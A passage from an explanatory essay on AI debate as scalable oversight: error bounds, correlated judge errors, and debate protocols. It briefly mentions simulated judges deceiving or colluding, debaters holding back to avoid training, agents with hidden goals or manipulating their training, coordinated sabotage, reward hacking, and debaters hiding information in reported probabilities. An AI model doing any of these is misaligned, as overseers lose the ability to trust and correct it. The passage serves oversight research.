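2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of wrong answers below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

In this safety case, ε counts every wrong answer, whereas a tail probability counts only the costly ones.

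The judge matters most for the second claim. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of an ideal computation, M, which would take too much compute to run. M would construct every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated judges rule on every end point. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, the judges would have to give a million verdicts. A debate follows only one path through this tree. They compare a debate to a game of Go, which gives evidence of who is the better player without exploring every possible move.

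The second claim holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and M's answers are mostly true. M could go wrong because of its structure. For example, a debater could define a term differently in two subclaims, and judges who see only the end points might never notice. M's verdicts could also be wrong, a risk that Buhl and colleagues split in two. H is the human judgement that S simulates.

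| Claim | Evidence proposed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| H has limited systematic error compared with the truth | Trial debates, with known answers in fields such as maths and checks for known biases elsewhere | Results in maths may not carry over, some biases may be unknown, and nobody knows how low the error must be |
| S has limited systematic error compared with H | Tests showing that S is incapable of strategic deception | The argument may fail for a sufficiently capable S |

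Both claims concern systematic error because random errors should cancel out over training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They chose AI research partly because they expect moral and emotional biases to matter less there, though people would still make reasoning errors.

The evidence proposed for the second row covers only deliberate deception, in which S misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. A test showing that S cannot scheme would not reveal ordinary errors, such as accepting empty answers. Developers would also have to compare S with people on the questions that debates produce, after both have followed the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference its title describes in an experiment that controlled for judges who already knew the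 answers. A model that matches people's first impressions may therefore fail to match the verdicts they reach after a debate.

An AI judge can still be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes systems trained on AI feedback less likely to exploit that feedback. The AI judge in the paper decides whether answers to mathematical questions are correct. Their correctness doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, so the result supports using the model as a judge of truth but doesn't show that the model predicts H.

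### How the regret bound adds up errors

To connect error rates with harm, Buhl and colleagues extend Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings. As before, ρ is the most value that one decision can lose and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Over T decisions, regret, the total value lost compared with an aligned system, is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is the loss from adapting when the cases change. It would remain even if the judge were perfect. But √T grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision from this term, ρk/√T, falls towards zero.

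The second term comes from the wrong answers that remain after training, including those that S and H wrongly reward. There are about ε′T of them, and the bound counts each at the maximum loss, ρ, because nobody knows which errors are harmful. The average loss per decision is ρε′, however long the system runs.

Suppose ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 1%. Ignoring constant factors, both terms are 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is 100,000 and the second is a million, so over a long deployment a more accurate judge helps more than faster retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest this bound as a possible form for their overall claim, but don't prove it.

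For the research agent, the safety case counts bad actions instead of adding up losses. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, an average of 1 in 1,000 is bad, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in 9 million contains ten or more. But an agent with the same average could take no bad actions in nine runs and ten in the tenth. The error rate alone therefore guarantees only that at most one run in ten contains enough bad actions to sabotage a paper. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to coordinate bad actions, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

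### Where one error is too many

The third and fourth claims fail in a high-stakes setting. The fourth fails by definition, because a single error can be unacceptable. The third fails because retraining after an error comes too late, so developers would need some other assurance that the system will behave as well in use as it did in training.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the case, though they are far from confident in either. One is to apply debate and retraining to candidate actions before the system takes any of them. If the error rate among candidates stays below ε, generating many candidates might reduce the loss further. They think this might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth. If each of ten candidates independently had a 1% chance of being bad, they would almost never all be bad, but something still has to choose between them. If S chooses, its errors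 affect the choice as they do in best-of-n selection.

The other idea is to make further use of the evidence for the first two claims. To support the first claim, developers must show that the debaters are not avoiding winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing those strategies. This may require a method for finding contexts in which a system would behave badly, and the same method could produce training cases that closely resemble deployment. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that people may make fewer errors when the consequences are worse, in which case the remaining errors would be minor.

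Researchers could test that last suggestion, and the little evidence so far is discouraging. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, though they had no opposing debater to point out the danger.

### How errors accumulate

If an argument needs n correct verdicts and each is wrong independently with probability p, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

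With 1,000 verdicts and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. In amplification, errors build up across levels. If a person splits each question into ten and needs every answer to be right, an error rate of 0.1% at the bottom becomes about 1% one level up, 10% two levels up and 63% three levels up.

Debate asks the judge only one question, but it still has this problem because the debaters influence which question that is. A dishonest debater needs only one point in the argument where the judge would rule wrongly, and the chance that such a point exists is 63%.

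A majority vote among three independent judges cuts the error rate per verdict from p to about 3p², so the chance of any error in 1,000 verdicts falls to about 0.3%. Christiano used the term reliability amplification for combining fallible copies of a system into one that fails less often. As with human labellers, this works only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes. The next table shows the case where some of each judge's errors fall on questions that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent.

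| Share of errors common to all three judges | Chance of at least one wrong majority in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 39% |
| All | 63% |

Even with a thousand judges who all share 10% of their errors, the chance would still be about 9.5%. Three copies of the same overseer model are probably near the bottom of the table.

Voting at every level can, in principle, stop errors from growing. With ten subquestions per question and three independent attempts, an error rate of p becomes about 3 × (10p)² = 300p² one level up, which is an improvement if p is below 1 in 300. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the rate falls to 3 in 10,000 and then to about 3 in 100,000. But if the three attempts share a tenth or more of their errors, voting no longer helps, because the shared errors alone keep the rate at about p or higher. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*,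 a list of open problems, asks for similar theorems about arguments in ordinary language. It also warns that judges' biases are highly correlated, both over time and between people.

When an argument needs every verdict to be right, it does no harm if the judge's errors cluster in the same argument. If all the errors fell within 1 argument in 1,000, only that argument would fail. Clustering is dangerous when pieces of evidence are supposed to support each other. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine AI agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next generation of agents is not pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 1 in 10 million. If they all rest on one theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 5% chance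 of being wrong, that chance is at least 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues attribute such correlations to the weights and training data that agents share, the biases that human reviewers share, and common assumptions and methods. Some dependencies appear only across a group of papers, not between any two of them. Others can arise suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on the assumption that it can't will fail at the same time.

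Existing versions of debate and amplification have no good way to account for how errors are related. In debate, the conclusion follows deductively from the subclaims, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, which requires knowing how the errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods are unsuitable for such assessments. They also object that these methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subquestion, when experts may still disagree on some of them. Splitting a question can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. As a first step, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well AI systems predict sets of correlated events.

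### Letting a debater overrule the judge

A debate could also tolerate some wrong verdicts without anyone knowing which ones are wrong. Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of the questions in μ, and he may replace the human's answer to any marked question.

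Bob can therefore mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct them, but he can also mark questions that people get right. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when some argument for the statement survives every rule that Bob could choose. An argument that needs a thousand correct verdicts fails if Bob overrules one of them, so Alice needs arguments with enough evidence to hold up even when some verdicts are overruled.

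The protocol works the same way for a simulated judge. If people are wrong on 2% of questions and S disagrees with them on 1%, an ε of 3% covers both kinds of error.

Bob's rule would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff starts from the same saved state each time it decides whether to mark a question, and developers test it on questions from μ to check that it does not mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving was also unsure what the protocol could guarantee for debaters with limited computing power.

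The choice of μ matters even more. It could be the natural distribution of questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warns that debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny share of the natural distribution. People could then be reliable on natural questions and still be wrong about nearly everything in a debate. How much this matters depends on which distribution developers use for each part of the protocol.

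| Low human error assumed on | Limit on Bob measured on | Result if debaters use strange questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural questions | Induced questions | People may be wrong every time, and Bob can correct only a few answers |
| Natural questions | Natural questions | Bob can correct every error but can also overrule every right answer, so Alice may be unable to prove anything |
| Induced questions | Induced questions | Bob can correct every error, but people must be reliable on the strange questions |

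Using induced questions for both is the only choice that could be safe and useful. Developers can collect these questions by running the trained debaters, but the questions may change whenever the debaters are retrained.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections. The first was that experiments can't verify ε, because many of the questions people would have to judge have no known answer to check theirs against. The second was an analogy in which the judge is an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will ever stop running, the debate is about one program, and μ covers all programs equally. The programs relevant to the debate are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overrule the oracle on all of them. Alice can then win only by proving the answer without the oracle.

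That analogy matches the middle row of the table. Measuring ε over only the questions this debate could reach would prevent the problem. But people's error rate would then have to be low in each debate, which is a much stronger assumption than a low average.

The reply to the first objection gave two ways to set ε. If larger teams with more time and expertise answer more accurately, developers who know μ can learn something about ε from those teams. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly.

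The first method provides real evidence and needs only a few hundred labels for an ε of 1%, but it misses any error the expert team also makes. The second finds the largest allowance the task can tolerate, which may still be smaller than people's true error rate. UK AISI has suggested that a debate could report uncertainty whenever Bob can reverse the result, which would at least show which conclusions depend on a few verdicts.

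### Arguments that tolerate small errors

Recursive debate has another weakness that remains even with a perfect judge. Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can quickly test whether a factor exists, and so know that one does, but neither can find it in a reasonable time, so Bob doesn't know which range to dispute. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

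In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to find which one is flawed. Alice picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to Bob's error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice earns little by disputing any one estimate. The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can produce estimates that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. To do this, Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step.

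This also gives Bob a way to defeat true claims, by making many estimates slightly too low. The stability condition excludes arguments that such small changes could overturn. A step is stable with constant s if the conclusion has probability at most sδ of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has probability at most δ of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this constant as ρ, but it is unrelated to the ρ in the regret bound.

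| The conclusion depends on | s |
|---|---|
| A majority of studies, with two-thirds in favour | 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | 50 |
| All of 99 subclaims being true | 99 |

In the first row, a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The conclusion can therefore be wrong at most four times as often as each study is.

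The definition allows the errors to be correlated in any way. If the judge's error rate on each final question is δ, the answer after d levels is still wrong with probability at most s^d × δ. With s = 4, three levels and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this bound is 6.4%. For an argument with ten subclaims at each level that must all be true, the same number of levels and error rate give a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing.

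The calculation helps when errors vary, for example between judges picked at random. If every judge would get a particular question wrong, δ is 1 for that question and the limit is useless, although a two-thirds majority of studies remains a majority if fewer than a sixth of them are judged wrongly. The published theorems don't cover judges' errors, because they treat human judgement as an oracle whose answers are correct by definition.

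The main theorem about training guarantees that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly once training reaches the right kind of equilibrium. It requires that Alice be able to answer every subclaim and that the argument be stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/s^(d+1) of questions. For a 95% guarantee with s = 4 and five levels (d = 5), that is about 2.4 questions in a million.

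Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that usefulness depends on stability but safety does not. With only unstable arguments, Alice loses on average even when the claim is true. UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step, such as interpreting the question, where a mistake spoils everything that follows. Three of the authors found an error in an earlier version of the proof, which had defined stability by the probability of each sub-answer given the others. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses each sub-answer's overall probability.

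This theorem guarantees good results only on average over questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for every question. In its protocol, Alice answers each subclaim, and Bob checks whether the argument's constant exceeds an agreed limit s. If it does, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob disputes a subclaim drawn at random, with probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1/s chance of picking a false subclaim. After d levels, the chance of reaching a question that exposes Alice is at least s^(−d).

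With s = 4 and five levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 3,100 debates are enough to expose it with 95% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every end point would take about 9.5 billion verdicts. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions.

They, too, depend on the assumption that the judge is always right. An honest Alice loses a debate whenever the judge is wrong about the final question. If that happens once in 1,000 debates, she loses at least one of the 3,100 about 95% of the time, so a single loss is little evidence of a false claim. Developers could compare Alice's loss rate with the judge's error rate on these questions, but they would have to know that error rate. A dishonest Alice could also look for false subclaims that the judge would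 accept.

A loss is strong evidence only if S is wrong on far fewer than s^(−d) of the questions that reach it. For an honest Alice to have less than a 5% chance of losing any of the 3,100 debates, the error rate has to be at most about 1 in 60,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing S on about 180,000 correctly labelled questions produced by the trained debaters and finding no errors.

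Asking the judge each question many times would average out random errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses an older protocol that does this, assuming that repeated answers are independent. The protocol's verifier can need millions of answers to settle a single dispute. Only a simulated human could supply that many, and repetition would not remove the simulation's systematic errors.

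Holland and colleagues also find a problem that remains even with a perfect judge. A debater often has several ways to win, and can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. In their model, the debater biases the probabilities it reports by too little to lose the debate. These biases carry information about an unrelated matter, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for biases that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy, but it requires more work from the verifier and doesn't rule out other hidden information in the debate.
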